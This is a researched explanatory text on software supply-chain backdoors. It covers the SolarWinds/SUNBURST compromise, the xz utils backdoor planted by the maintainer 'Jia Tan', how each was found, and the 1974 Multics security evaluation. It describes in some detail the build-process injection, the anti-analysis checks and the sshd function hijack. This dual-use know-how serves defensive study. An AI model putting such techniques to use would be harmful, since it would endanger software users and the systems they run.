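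The attackers soon stopped depending on SUNBURST at the organisations they chose. FireEye found that in at least one case they used it to install a second program, TEARDROP, which ran only in memory and loaded a remote-control tool. They preferred to use genuine user names and passwords, and they removed their backdoors once they could log in remotely with them. They gave their own servers the names of the victim's machines and mostly connected from IP addresses in the victim's country. They also repeated SUNSPOT's trick on a small scale, replacing a legitimate utility with their own, running it, and putting the original back.

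### Victim counts

SolarWinds notified about 33,000 Orion customers in December 2020 and estimated that fewer than 18,000 might have installed an affected version, according to Security Affairs' *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted*. The 18,000 figure, which became the best-known number from the attack, comes from download records, and SolarWinds has complained that news reports used it as the number of customers hacked.

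The backdoor could not have worked for many of those customers. Some downloaded the update but never installed it. Others installed it on a server without internet access, so SUNBURST could not reach the intruders. SolarWinds examined a sample of DNS data and concluded that only a very small proportion of the rest had any contact with the intruders' second server. It estimates that fewer than 100 customers were hacked through SUNBURST.

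In February 2021, Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, said in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021) that the intruders had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 private companies. An earlier joint statement by government agencies, which TechTarget quotes, had put the number of compromised agencies at "fewer than ten".

| What the figure counts | Figure | Source |
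|---|---|---|
| Orion customers whom SolarWinds notified | about 33,000 | Security Affairs |
| Customers who may have received an affected update | up to 18,000 | SolarWinds |
| Customers hacked through SUNBURST | fewer than 100 | SolarWinds |
| Private companies compromised | about 100 | White House |
| US federal agencies compromised | 9 | White House, GAO |

The government's estimate of nine agencies and about 100 companies is higher than the company's estimate of "fewer than 100", but the two may not count the same thing. CISA describes the Orion updates as only one of the ways the intruders first got into organisations, so the government's figure may include victims they reached by another route. Ramakrishna argued that these other routes made "SolarWinds attack" the wrong name for the campaign. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but his claim about them matches CISA's account.

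The smaller numbers are due more to the intruders' choices than to any limit on what they could do. GAO says that the victims were customers of high intelligence value and the main purpose was espionage, but that the same access would have allowed far more destructive operations.

### Who did it, and how they first got in

In February 2021 Neuberger said only that the intruders were "likely of Russian origin". On 15 April the US government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, and announced sanctions in the White House's *Fact Sheet Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021). Nextgov's *The Hack Roundup* (2021) quotes the government's statement that US intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in this assessment. Stubbs and Satter reported for Reuters that Russia denied any connection when the attack became public.

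The companies that investigated were slower than the government to name the intruders. In January 2021, CrowdStrike did not attribute the tools to any known group, and SolarWinds had not independently verified who the intruders were. In May 2022, FireEye reached the same conclusion as the government when it merged its file on the intruders with its file on APT29, another name for the SVR's hackers.

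Investigators have not established how the attackers first got into SolarWinds. They narrowed it down to three likely routes: a previously unknown flaw in another company's product, repeated password guessing, or tricking an employee into giving away credentials. They could not determine which one the attackers used, or rule out access before January 2019, because SolarWinds no longer had the data from that time.

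The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which sued the company in 2023, was more specific about the first access it could confirm. According to Holland & Knight's summary of the complaint, the intruders entered SolarWinds' virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff connect from outside, in January 2019, using stolen credentials and a device the company did not manage. This allegation doesn't explain how they got the credentials. In a passage of the complaint quoted by TechTarget, the SEC acknowledges that they may have entered earlier "and through other means".

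### The assumptions that failed

SolarWinds relied on several assumptions, most of which it may never have written down:

- **The compiler reads what is in the repository.** This was false whenever SUNSPOT was at work, and the company's later safeguards, including its signature, depended on it.
- **Only the company's own programs run on the build machine.** SUNSPOT looked like a Windows component, and nobody found it there until after the attack became public.
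- **A build without errors or warnings is a sound build.** The intruders wrote SUNSPOT specifically to satisfy this test.
- **Whoever logs in with valid credentials is entitled to them.** The intruders used stolen ones for more than a year before the first affected update.

Their customers made a different set:

- **A signed update from the maker is safe to install.** Few customers could have done without this one. They did not have Orion's source code, and updating promptly is normally good practice, but here the customers who never installed the update were the ones who escaped.
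- **A harmful program will show itself in early testing.** SUNBURST waited for up to two weeks.
- **Traffic that looks like Orion's is Orion's.** The same reasoning applied to logins from nearby addresses. Neuberger said that the intruders' use of servers inside the United States had made them harder for the government to see.
- **The Orion server can be allowed to contact any address on the internet.** This was the easiest assumption to drop. Orion can run without internet access, as Ramakrishna pointed out, and on a server without it SUNBURST had no way to receive an order.

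## How did a volunteer put a backdoor into xz utils?

A person using the name Jia Tan put a backdoor into xz utils in early 2024. Jia Tan was one of the project's two maintainers, whereas SolarWinds' intruders had to break in and hide from the company's staff. After more than two years of helpful work, Jia Tan published versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, which could let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in.

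### Why a login server loaded a compression library

xz utils makes files smaller without losing any data. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, point out that package installers and the Linux kernel itself use it. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) gives a figure of nearly 30,000 dependent packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two popular distributions (packaged versions) of Linux. Other programs use xz by loading its library, liblzma.

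The attacker targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote servers. Its server program, sshd, answers connections from the network and controls who can log in. OpenSSH does not itself use liblzma, but distributions often adapt the programs they package, and their changes linked the two.

On many distributions, systemd starts and supervises other programs, and services should notify it once they are running. Debian, Fedora and some others patched sshd to send this notice through systemd's library, libsystemd, which depended on liblzma. A library runs inside the program that loads it, with that program's privileges, so code hidden in liblzma could interfere with sshd. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS did not patch sshd this way, so their versions of sshd did not load liblzma.

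xz was also a small project. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, a study of the attack based on the project's records, describe a quiet repository with a single developer and about ten active people in its chat channel. They think this made it attractive to the attacker.

### Jia Tan and the complaints on the mailing list

The single developer was Lasse Collin, who had maintained xz without pay since 2009. Russ Cox reconstructed what happened to him in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

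Jia Tan sent a first patch to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021. The patch added a settings file for text editors. More patches followed, and Collin first accepted one into the repository on 7 February 2022.

On 22 April 2022 someone named Jigar Kumar complained that one of Jia Tan's patches was still waiting. Collin had already accepted four others. On 19 May someone named Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for his slowness the same day. He wrote that Jia Tan had been helping him privately and might have a bigger role in future, because his own resources were too limited.

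The complaints then became harsher. Kumar wrote on 7 June that nothing would progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded the list that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Two weeks later Ens said he was sorry about Collin's mental health problems and suggested that he hand over part of the work. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

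Kumar and Ens were probably invented. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who noticed that many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack* adds that, for complainers who used Proton Mail, the encryption keys were created on the day of their first post or a few days before. Users can replace these keys, so the accounts may have been older. Przymus and Durieux found no direct link between these accounts and Jia Tan's.

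The effect of the complaints is also unclear. Before the harshest messages arrived, Collin had already suggested a bigger role for Jia Tan. He said there was too much work for one person, which was true. The complaints may only have hurried a decision he was already close to making.

By 30 December 2022 Jia Tan was adding changes directly to the repository, which required commit access (permission to change it). Collin published version 5.4.1 on 11 January 2023, and Jia Tan published 5.4.2 on 18 March. Przymus and Durieux put Jia Tan's first release earlier, on 13 December 2022, but *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) gives March, as Cox does. Przymus and Durieux also say that Jia Tan's involvement lasted 2.6 years, but the dates they give, 29 October 2021 and 28 March 2024, are about two years and five months apart.

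### Two years of mostly ordinary work

Przymus and Durieux collected 1,020 commits (recorded changes to the repository), 307 mailing-list messages and 2,944 events from GitHub, a code-hosting site. They labelled more than 91,000 changed lines by type. Jia Tan concentrated on contributing code in 2022, then shifted in 2023 to maintenance, such as translations, the build system and automated tests. Coding increased again in early 2024, when the backdoor was added.

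Over the whole period, Jia Tan made more changes to documentation and translations than to program code. These changes attracted little scrutiny and kept the account visibly active. Przymus and Durieux suspect that Jia Tan used automatic translation, because the translations covered so many languages. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code, answered questions, announced releases and gradually took over jobs from Collin.

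Some of this housekeeping gave Jia Tan control over parts of the project. When xz moved to GitHub, Jia Tan set up the project's space there and so owned it. Bug reports began going to an address that reached both Jia Tan and Collin. In January 2024 Jia Tan moved the xz web page to GitHub too. Collin kept sole control of the project's older website and its repositories.

After the attack, Collin reviewed the commits one by one and published his notes on the Tukaani site, the project's home page. He marked most of those from before 2024 "OK". For others, he noted a memory leak, a typing mistake or an unnecessary addition that Jia Tan kept insisting on until Collin gave in. The notes read like a review of a keen but imperfect colleague's work. Collin lists a January 2024 commit as the first that prepared for the backdoor.

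Eight commits were malicious. Przymus and Durieux admit that, even in hindsight, Jia Tan's behaviour is hard to distinguish from an enthusiastic newcomer's. If maintainers treated every such volunteer as a suspect, they would soon have no help.

### The ifunc hook and the OSS-Fuzz request

The backdoor used a feature named ifunc, short for "indirect function", to run inside sshd before anyone logged in. A library can contain several versions of the same function, for example a faster one for newer processors. When a program starts, the loader, which connects the program to its libraries, calls a small piece of code named the resolver to choose a version. The resolver runs while the table the program uses to find each function can still be changed.

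In June 2023 a newcomer, Hans Jansen, sent patches that used ifunc to select a faster checksum routine in liblzma. Collin reworked the code and Jia Tan merged it. The change did make liblzma slightly faster, and Przymus and Durieux leave open whether the patches were part of the plan. But Jansen returned in March 2024 to urge Debian to adopt the backdoored version, which makes an innocent explanation hard to believe.

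xz was also one of the projects that Google tests through OSS-Fuzz, a free service that feeds programs large amounts of unusual input to find errors. In March 2023 Jia Tan replaced Collin as the main contact there, with Collin's approval. On 7 July Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to switch off ifunc in its tests of xz, on the ground that it clashed with one of the testing tools.

OSS-Fuzz's software checked whether the request came from a listed contact who had contributed to the project before. Jia Tan met both conditions, so the software labelled the request "ready to merge", and the change was soon merged. A Google engineer later explained that developers decide which parts of their project OSS-Fuzz tests. Google's service therefore relied on Collin's earlier decision to trust Jia Tan. Lins and colleagues say the request removed checks that might have exposed the backdoor, while Cox thinks it may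 have been innocuous on its own. The clash with ifunc was real, and the code that activated the backdoor was never in the repository, so the tests might have missed it anyway.

### A release archive that differed from the repository

Jia Tan still had to get the malicious code into liblzma without putting it where a programmer would read it. Cox's *The xz attack shell script* (2024) divides the attack into an object file (compiled machine code) and a script that adds that file to the build.

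On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added both pieces to the repository, disguised as test files. Such files were unlikely to raise suspicion, because a compression library needs damaged and unusual files to test against, and people can't read compressed data. According to project notes written long before Jia Tan arrived, many of the test files had no source code because they were made by hand. Freund (2024), who disclosed the attack in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, observed that no test in version 5.6.0 used Jia Tan's files. Collin corrects this slightly in his notes, because the test script tries to decompress every file in that folder.

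The test files did nothing by themselves. The instructions that activated them were only in the release archive. Archives for projects like xz normally contain files that the repository lacks, such as a configuration script that adapts the build to each computer. The maintainer generates this script in advance so that users don't need the tools that create it. Version 5.6.0's archive had another such file, `build-to-host.m4`. A file with that name belongs to a standard set, so its presence was unremarkable, but Jia Tan had altered its contents.

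Jia Tan made the archives containing the altered file by hand, signed them and uploaded them alongside the ones GitHub generates automatically from the repository. Anyone who downloaded the repository or an automatic archive got the disguised payload, but not the altered file with the instructions for unpacking it.

When a distribution's packager built xz from Jia Tan's archive, the following happened:

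1. The packager ran the configuration script as usual. The altered file had added hidden commands to it, which unpacked a second script from one of the test files.
2. The second script checked where it was running. It continued only on Linux for x86-64 processors (the type in most PCs and servers), with the standard GNU compiler and linker, and as part of a package build in the Debian or RPM format. Fedora and openSUSE use RPM.
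3. If any check failed, the script stopped and the build produced a clean library.
4. If they all succeeded, the script changed the build instructions, unpacked the object file from another test file and added it to liblzma.

Freund thinks the attacker restricted the backdoor to package builds in order to hamper investigators. A programmer who compiled the same archive at home would get a library without the backdoor. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) points out that the attacker didn't change the main C code or the ordinary build instructions in the repository, since a change there would have been obvious.

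The distributions' normal build process assembled the xz backdoor from an archive they had chosen to download, so the attacker, unlike the SolarWinds intruders, didn't have to break into anyone's build machine.

### From a login attempt to a command

On an affected system, sshd loaded liblzma as it started. The loader called Jia Tan's replacement for the checksum routine's resolver. This code first checked where it was running, and stopped if the program wasn't sshd or if it found signs that someone had started the program by hand or was running a debugging tool.

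If the checks succeeded, the code looked for `RSA_public_decrypt`, a function sshd uses to check the signature when someone logs in with an RSA key. The loader had not yet reached that function, so the code arranged to be notified when it did. It then replaced the function's address with the address of its own code. The altered address was already in the address table when the system locked the table to prevent tampering.

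From then on, sshd passed the key data of anyone attempting such a login to the attacker's code. For ordinary users, the code called the normal function and the login worked as before. If the data contained a command signed with the attacker's private key, the code ran it with full control of the machine before the login was complete. *Persistent Risk* (2025), by Binarly, a security firm that analysed the code, lists three functions that the code intercepted, all of which handle such keys.

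Only the holder of the private key could use the backdoor. Analysts who took the xz code apart found only the public key, which can verify the attacker's signature but not produce one, whereas anyone who read Thompson's code could find his password. The signature check also stopped other criminals from using the backdoor, and their break-ins might have exposed it.

Jia Tan also sabotaged Landlock, a Linux feature that limits what a program can do. The xz build checks whether the computer supports Landlock by compiling a tiny test program. In late February, Jia Tan put a stray full stop into that program so that it could never compile, and the build always treated Landlock as missing. Landlock protects the `xz` command and is unrelated to sshd. Cox suspects the change was preparation for something else but cannot tell what.

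### The hurry to get into distributions

Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 on 24 February 2024, and Debian added it to "unstable", its development version, two days later. The next day Jia Tan began emailing a Fedora developer to get it into Fedora 40. On 5 March, 5.6.0 reached Debian's "testing" version, which would become the next stable release.

On 29 February, a systemd contributor who did not know about the backdoor proposed that libsystemd stop loading liblzma automatically. The proposal was one of several meant to reduce systemd's dependencies, and the project accepted it on 5 March. Once distributions adopted the new systemd, their sshd would no longer have loaded the corrupted library at startup.

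According to Cox, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont suggested that the attacker sped up because they knew of this plan. The proposal came after version 5.6.0, so it can't have prompted that release, but systemd's developers had already mentioned the idea twice in late January. Przymus and Durieux instead attribute the timing to the new versions that Red Hat and Debian were due to publish that spring. Both explanations could be true.

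On 4 March the backdoor began to cause errors that users of Red Hat's distributions saw in Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. Jia Tan published a false fix on 8 March and the real one the next day, which replaced the two test files. Jia Tan wrote in the accompanying note that the old files contained random data and that the new ones would be easier to reproduce. Version 5.6.1 came out the same day. Late in the month Jansen and several other unknown accounts pressed Debian to adopt it, which Debian did on 27 March. On 28 March Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to adopt it too, and Freund privately warned Debian and other distributions.

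By then Debian had shipped backdoored packages in its unstable and testing versions. Red Hat confirmed that they were also in Fedora Rawhide, the development version, and in the Fedora 40 beta. Binarly also lists openSUSE. Arch had packaged 5.6.1 and Gentoo 5.6.0, but neither patched sshd, so the attack on logins would not have worked there. Przymus and Durieux know of no case of anyone using the backdoor, and the affected releases did not get beyond testing.

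Copies remained in circulation much longer. In August 2025, more than a year after the backdoor became public, Binarly reported that 12 Debian images containing it were still available on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-made software environments. Others had built more images on these, bringing the total to more than 35. In four cases, the affected image was the newest its makers offered. Binarly had searched only a small part of the library and only for Debian images, so the true number is probably higher. It asked Debian's maintainers to remove their images, but they left them in place and advised users to choose current ones. The danger is small, since an attacker would need the private key and a running SSH server they could reach.

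### Who was Jia Tan?

Nobody has publicly established who was behind the account. *Half a Second* (Mastronardi, 2026; last updated July 2026), a book about the attack, says the operator may never be identified.

Freund considered whether someone had hijacked an honest maintainer's account, but thought this less likely because Jia Tan had spent weeks discussing the supposed fixes on various mailing lists. Collin is not a plausible suspect. GitHub suspended his account along with Jia Tan's but restored it within days, and Cox saw no sign that Collin had acted in bad faith.

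Many people suspect a government, mainly because the operation took such patience. Akamai's *Porte dérobée dans XZ Utils*, an analysis by an internet services company, says that such long operations are usually the work of state-sponsored groups, but does not name one. A system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation told The Intercept that nothing yet showed whether a state, a criminal group or a single rogue developer was responsible. A discussion published by the security firm Duo raised the possibility that a team had shared the name. The pseudonymous security researcher The Grugq guessed from the style of the operation that it was the work of Russia's SVR, the service that the US government blamed for SolarWinds.

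The time zones recorded in the repository have prompted much of the speculation about Jia Tan. In *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, Colomar (2024) counted 676 of Jia Tan's commits marked eight hours ahead of Universal Time, which fits China and several of its neighbours. Another ten were marked three hours ahead, and four were marked two hours ahead. Some analysts took these 14 as slips showing that Jia Tan was in an Eastern European time zone and had faked the Asian one.

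Collin's explanation is that he and Jia Tan sometimes agreed to record commits in each other's name, and that some ways of rearranging commits also reset the date. Finland, where Collin is from, is two hours ahead of UTC in winter and three in summer, so commits that had passed through his computer would show those offsets. In any case, a programmer can set a computer's clock to any time zone, so even the other 676 commits are weak evidence.

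In November 2021 another project, libarchive, accepted a change from the same account that replaced a safe function for printing error messages with a less safe one. Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher, called the change "pretty minor" but suspicious in hindsight, and the project reversed it. Lins and colleagues could not determine whether it was connected to the xz attack. *Beneath the Mask* (2025), a study of contributor behaviour, concludes from existing timelines that the deception probably extended well beyond one account and one project.

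### A genuine signature from the attacker

Collin confirmed in his public statement, *xz backdoor*, that Jia Tan had created and signed the corrupted archives. A packager who checked the signature on version 5.6.0 would have found it valid, because Jia Tan was one of the project's maintainers.

SolarWinds' signature was genuine too, but the company was a victim of the attack, and an employee who had noticed SUNSPOT would have reported it. With xz, the attacker, Jia Tan, was in charge of the release. *Beneath the Mask* notes that Jia Tan published it without another maintainer reviewing it first. Stronger passwords or a better-guarded signing key would have made no difference, because Jia Tan had legitimate access. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) therefore treats xz as the case that shows the limit of checking signatures at installation.

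On 20 March 2024, eight days before Freund's warning, Collin proposed listing himself and Jia Tan as maintainers of the xz code in the Linux kernel. Cox thinks this would have given Jia Tan leverage for later work.

The clean-up also differed from that at SolarWinds, where the repository had not been compromised. Collin had to treat everything Jia Tan had contributed as suspect, including the code that worked. He removed ifunc support and released a clean version on 29 May 2024, two months after the disclosure.

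## How were the backdoors discovered?

FireEye found the SolarWinds backdoor while investigating a break-in on its own network. Andres Freund, a database developer, found the xz backdoor because logins to his computer had become slow. Neither had set out to look for a corrupted component. Earlier in 2020, at least three other organisations had traced suspicious activity to a server running Orion, the SolarWinds product that contained the backdoor, but none of them worked out the cause.

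### The second phone

Late in November 2020, FireEye's security staff got an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone. Logging in required both a password and a code sent to a phone, so an intruder with the password could use the new phone to get the code. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told two House committees that such registrations are common when a popular new phone comes out. His staff asked the employee anyway and learned that he had not registered the second phone.

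More than 100 people worked on the investigation almost around the clock. They soon saw signs of a foreign intelligence service, and they found that the intruders had taken the tools FireEye uses to test its customers' defences. FireEye announced the break-in on 8 December, before it knew how the intruders had got in.

According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Mandia later said that the earliest trace dated from spring 2020 and came from a system connected to Orion. By then the investigators had run out of nearly every other lead. They decompiled all of Orion, turning the finished program back into readable code, and found the backdoor. They told SolarWinds on 12 December, four days after the announcement.

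According to Mandia, SUNBURST itself did not trigger an alarm. The intruders had been inside FireEye since the spring, and by November they were using an employee's login, which required them to register a phone of their own. SUNBURST's precautions could not hide that registration, and the security staff could check it by asking the employee.

Mandia's investigators left Orion until late, which made sense because decompiling a large product takes rare skills and there were easier leads to try first. Mandia does not mention confidence in SolarWinds as a reason for any delay. The investigators found the backdoor within about three weeks of the alert.

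### Earlier warnings about Orion

Most public information about the earlier warnings comes from the SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024) in its lawsuit against SolarWinds and Timothy Brown, the company's head of information security. The SEC quotes internal messages and sworn testimony, but its allegations never went to trial. Prentice reported for Reuters that a judge had dismissed many of the charges. The SEC announced in a November 2025 notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown*, that it was dropping the case for good.

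A US government agency installed Orion on trial in May 2020 and saw it contacting websites for no reason the agency could identify. In June it asked SolarWinds to investigate. The SEC does not name the agency, but Brown called it "DOJ", the Department of Justice, in his testimony. Techzine's *Department of Justice already knew of SolarWinds hack in May 2020*, which summarises Wired's reporting, gives the same month. It adds that the department had not yet signed a contract with SolarWinds and apparently did not realise what the traffic meant.

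SolarWinds' staff traced the traffic to a part of Orion called the BusinessLayer and found that it was trying to send out information about the customer's network. They also noticed that the attackers were imitating SolarWinds' own communication protocols. These findings all fit SUNBURST, but the staff did not find the cause.

Brown thought that the attacker might already have been on the agency's network, or that attackers might have been studying Orion to use it in larger attacks. As the SEC quotes him, he did not consider that SolarWinds itself might have shipped the malicious code. Another employee came closer, writing to a colleague about a worry that there were "other cases like this but unnoticed".

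SolarWinds scored security incidents from 0 to 3, and staff had to tell the chief executive about any that scored 2 or more. The company gave this incident a 0, although a problem that could affect several customers was supposed to score at least 2.

In October 2020 a customer that the SEC calls "Cybersecurity Firm B" reported that the BusinessLayer had contacted a website and downloaded a malicious file. Several SolarWinds employees noticed the similarity to the government case. On a call on 5 November, the firm asked whether SolarWinds had seen Orion do this before. An employee said no, then messaged a colleague, "Well I just lied." SolarWinds blamed a known flaw that the firm had supposedly failed to patch. The firm was not convinced and urged SolarWinds to treat it as an outside attack. SolarWinds gave this incident a 0 too, on the ground that it affected only one customer.

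Firm B may have been Palo Alto Networks, although the SEC doesn't identify it. A few days after FireEye's disclosure, Palo Alto Networks (2020) said that its software had blocked an attempt to download Cobalt Strike, a remote-control tool that attackers often use, onto one of its SolarWinds servers. The company investigated, secured its network and "thought this was an isolated incident". If it was Firm B, it had asked the one company that knew of a similar case and received a false answer.

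Volexity, a firm that investigates break-ins, was called to a US think tank where intruders were reading email, and concluded that the think tank's SolarWinds server was the likely source. In a statement quoted in Vumetric's *Group Behind SolarWinds Hack Bypassed MFA to Access Emails* (2020), Volexity said it could not report the breach to SolarWinds because it did not fully understand how the breach had occurred. It identified the intruders only after FireEye published technical clues for recognising them.

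Security specialists disagreed about whether SolarWinds had missed a real chance to discover the attack. In January 2021, the company acknowledged that two customers had made inquiries and said that two outside security firms had helped investigate the earlier one, also without success. Brandon Hoffman of the security company Netenrich argued in SC Media's *Sunspot malware scoured servers for SolarWinds builds that it could weaponize* that the inquiries should have exposed the attack if they were related to it. He admitted that an outsider could not tell how far the investigators had looked.

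Oliver Tavakoli of Vectra, another security company, was more forgiving. He told SC Media that SolarWinds had probably received hundreds of inquiries in that period and that a pattern in two of them would have been hard to see. He thought SolarWinds might have noticed it if the two incidents were very similar, somebody connected them, and somebody was explicitly looking for a supply-chain attack. The messages that the SEC later published suggest that the incidents were similar and that staff connected them within weeks, but nobody seems to have been looking for a supply-chain attack.

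Confidence in the vendor probably delayed the right conclusion at SolarWinds. The staff were willing to believe that Orion had flaws, and they had found so many that in September a manager asked Brown and others to accept the risk, because engineers could not keep up. Another flaw was therefore always a plausible explanation, and it gave them no reason to suspect the company's own build system.

The customers' role is harder to judge. The Justice Department and Firm B both suspected Orion, but they asked SolarWinds to investigate. This is normal with a faulty product, but it works only if the maker can find the fault and is honest about it. Volexity suspected the right server but couldn't explain how it had been compromised. Attackers can take over a server in many ways, and most investigators would have thought a corrupted update from the software's maker was one of the less likely ones.

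Mandia asked Congress for a confidential reporting system modelled on the one in US aviation, which lets pilots and controllers report problems without fear of punishment. With such a system, Volexity could have reported a suspicion it could not prove, and someone might have compared it with the other two cases.

### Half a second

In the weeks before 29 March 2024, Freund noticed that SSH logins on computers running Debian's development version were using a lot of processor time and that Valgrind was reporting errors. He measured the delay by trying to log in to his own machine under a user name that did not exist. The machine took 0.299 seconds to refuse the login with the clean library and 0.807 seconds with the backdoored one.

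The extra half second came from the backdoor's slow search through long tables of function names in memory to find the function it was designed to replace. The Valgrind errors occurred because the memory layout in some configurations differed from the one the backdoor was written for.

At first, the delay disappeared when Freund started the SSH server by hand, because the backdoor checked for programs started that way. He worked out which signs it checked for, including a setting named `TERM` that describes the user's terminal, and could then turn the backdoor on and off. On his older machine, the server took about half a second just to print its help text when `TERM` was unset, and the delay went away when he set it.

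He then recorded the processor's path through the program in both states, found where the two paths diverged, and used a debugger to examine what happened around that point. The check that Jia Tan had written to frustrate investigators thus let Freund run a controlled experiment. Similarly, FireEye noted that the SolarWinds intruders' efforts to avoid detection "also offer some opportunities for detection".

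Freund also suspected the wrong party at first. He assumed that someone had tampered with Debian's package, and sent a first report to Debian's security team. Then he found that the xz project's release archives contained a line that was missing from its repository. Trusting the project misled him for a while, but he could correct the mistake himself because the archives and the repository were both public.

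Once he suspected the project, he deliberately did not report the problem there. Jia Tan had already published a false fix for the Valgrind errors and might have responded to a report of slow logins with another false fix.

### Was it luck?

FireEye reported SUNBURST 263 days after SolarWinds signed the first component containing it. Freund publicly reported the xz backdoor 34 days after the release of version 5.6.0.

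In CRN's *SolarWinds Should Have Been More ‘Vigilant’*, Palo Alto Networks chief executive Nikesh Arora said the SolarWinds attackers were skilled but "got lucky" when the software went unnoticed for six to nine months. The earlier warnings partly support him. The Justice Department noticed odd traffic about two months after SolarWinds signed the update, and a better investigation that summer could have ended the campaign roughly half a year sooner.

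The defenders seem to have been lucky with xz. Freund wrote that "luckily" few distributions had adopted the affected versions yet. He also needed a symptom to notice, and both of the symptoms he found came from faults in Jia Tan's programming. A slow search caused the delay, and a wrong assumption about memory caused the errors. Similar accidents exposed earlier backdoors. The compiler at PWB kept growing, and a backdoor in the Multics operating system produced an odd error return.

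Many open-source programmers, however, believe that when anyone can read the code, somebody will eventually find what is wrong with it. On the day of the disclosure, a contributor to the same mailing list who uses the name Solar Designer pointed out that many people besides Freund had helped. Freund agreed and regretted not having made this clearer. Florian Weimer had isolated the injected code, and Vegard Nossum had written a script that checks whether a machine is likely to be vulnerable, but both joined in after Freund had noticed that something was wrong.

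Open code seems to have helped more with tracing the problem than with noticing it. A slow login is just as noticeable in a closed product, and FireEye showed that a determined team can find a backdoor in closed code. But FireEye needed specialists who could reconstruct a program from its machine instructions. Freund, who said he was neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer, could look up the suspicious line in public files and show it to everyone else.

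Having more observers also makes discovery more likely, but not necessarily early. If the backdoor had reached the stable versions of Debian and Fedora, logins would have slowed on every affected server, and another engineer would probably have eventually asked why. By then, the holder of the private key could have entered a huge number of machines. SolarWinds also had many customers, and several noticed something unusual. FireEye found the backdoor because it kept investigating after ruling out the easy explanations and reverse-engineered the product.

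### The backdoors nobody has found

All of this evidence comes from backdoors that somebody discovered. Because of this selection effect, it may be a poor guide to backdoors that nobody has found.

If each planted backdoor independently has a 20% chance of being discovered, and defenders have found five, the natural estimate is that attackers planted 5 ÷ 0.20 = 25, of which 20 are still hidden. This estimate is rough because the number discovered varies by chance. Defenders would find five or more about one time in six if attackers had planted only 15, and five or fewer about as often if attackers had planted 40.

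The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows whether the chance of discovery is really 20%. Finding five backdoors would suggest that ten were planted if the chance is 50%, or a hundred if it is 5%, and the number found can't show which is right. Someone could measure the rate by planting harmless backdoors and counting how many other people find. Thompson did roughly this at PWB, but only once.

The chance of discovery also depends on how careful the attacker is. Suppose there are ten careless backdoors, each with a 40% chance of discovery, and fifty careful ones, each with a 2% chance. On average, defenders would find four of the careless ones and one of the careful ones. From these five cases they might conclude that attackers usually make mistakes, although fifty of the sixty backdoors were careful.

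Detection times have the same bias, because a backdoor that nobody has found yet is missing from any average. Suppose defenders have found five backdoors out of ten, after 150 days on average, while the other five are still running after several years. The published average would be 150 days, but the true average would be much longer, and nobody could calculate it. The 263 days for SolarWinds and 34 days for xz are likewise detection times for backdoors that people found.

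None of this proves that many hidden backdoors exist. We would also know of five if attackers had planted only five and defenders were very good at finding them. An operation like the xz one takes years of work, which must limit how many people attempt it. But the mistakes in the known cases are weak evidence that attackers generally make them. If Jia Tan had written a faster search and got the memory layout right, Freund would not have seen either of the symptoms that made him investigate.

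## Had anyone foreseen these attacks?

After a successful attack, people often say that it was "outside the threat model". This may mean that nobody had imagined such an attack, that defenders knew of the danger but left it out because it seemed unlikely or too expensive to deal with, or that somebody had listed the danger but there was no working check for it. Only the first is a good excuse. Leaving out a known danger is a judgement that others can examine, and listing it without a working check is a failure to act on it effectively.

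Two US Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, had described all three attacks in outline by 1974.

### The Multics evaluation

In the early 1970s the Air Force wanted people with Secret clearance and people with Top Secret clearance to use the same Multics system in the Pentagon at the same time. Its designers had made security a main goal from the start, and when the Air Force proposed to improve it further, the manufacturer, Honeywell, declined because it thought the system was secure enough. The Air Force then looked for evidence that it was not. Karger and Schell (1974) broke into Multics and reported their findings in *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis*.

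An intruder who depends on a flaw loses access when somebody repairs it. Karger and Schell therefore expected a professional to use a flaw to install a backdoor, and they listed the places where one could be installed. At the manufacturer, a programmer could be an enemy agent, or an outsider could get into the development machine and alter unfinished software. During distribution, someone could intercept an update in the mail and change it, or send customers a false update on forged stationery. At the customer's site, an intruder could alter the stored copies.

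The outsider on the development machine is what happened at SolarWinds, and Jia Tan was roughly the programmer who is an agent.

Karger and Schell described a compiler backdoor of the kind Thompson later built, which would add a backdoor to the operating system and survive recompilation of the compiler. They put the cost at perhaps five times the level in their table of expenses, which listed 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time for the whole exercise, and 18 hours and $80 for planting one backdoor. They thought a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience of Multics could have done the work, and that a foreign agent would consider even several hundred times the cost nominal.

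In his lecture, Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force document he could not identify. It was this report, and after Karger and Schell gave him a new copy, he corrected the citation in a reprint.

### A backdoor in the Pentagon

Karger and Schell also wanted to know whether Honeywell would notice a backdoor or ship it to customers. They planted theirs on the machine at MIT where programmers developed Multics. They practised first on another Multics computer, because a crash at MIT could have given them away. (They crashed the MIT machine twice anyway, through typing errors.)

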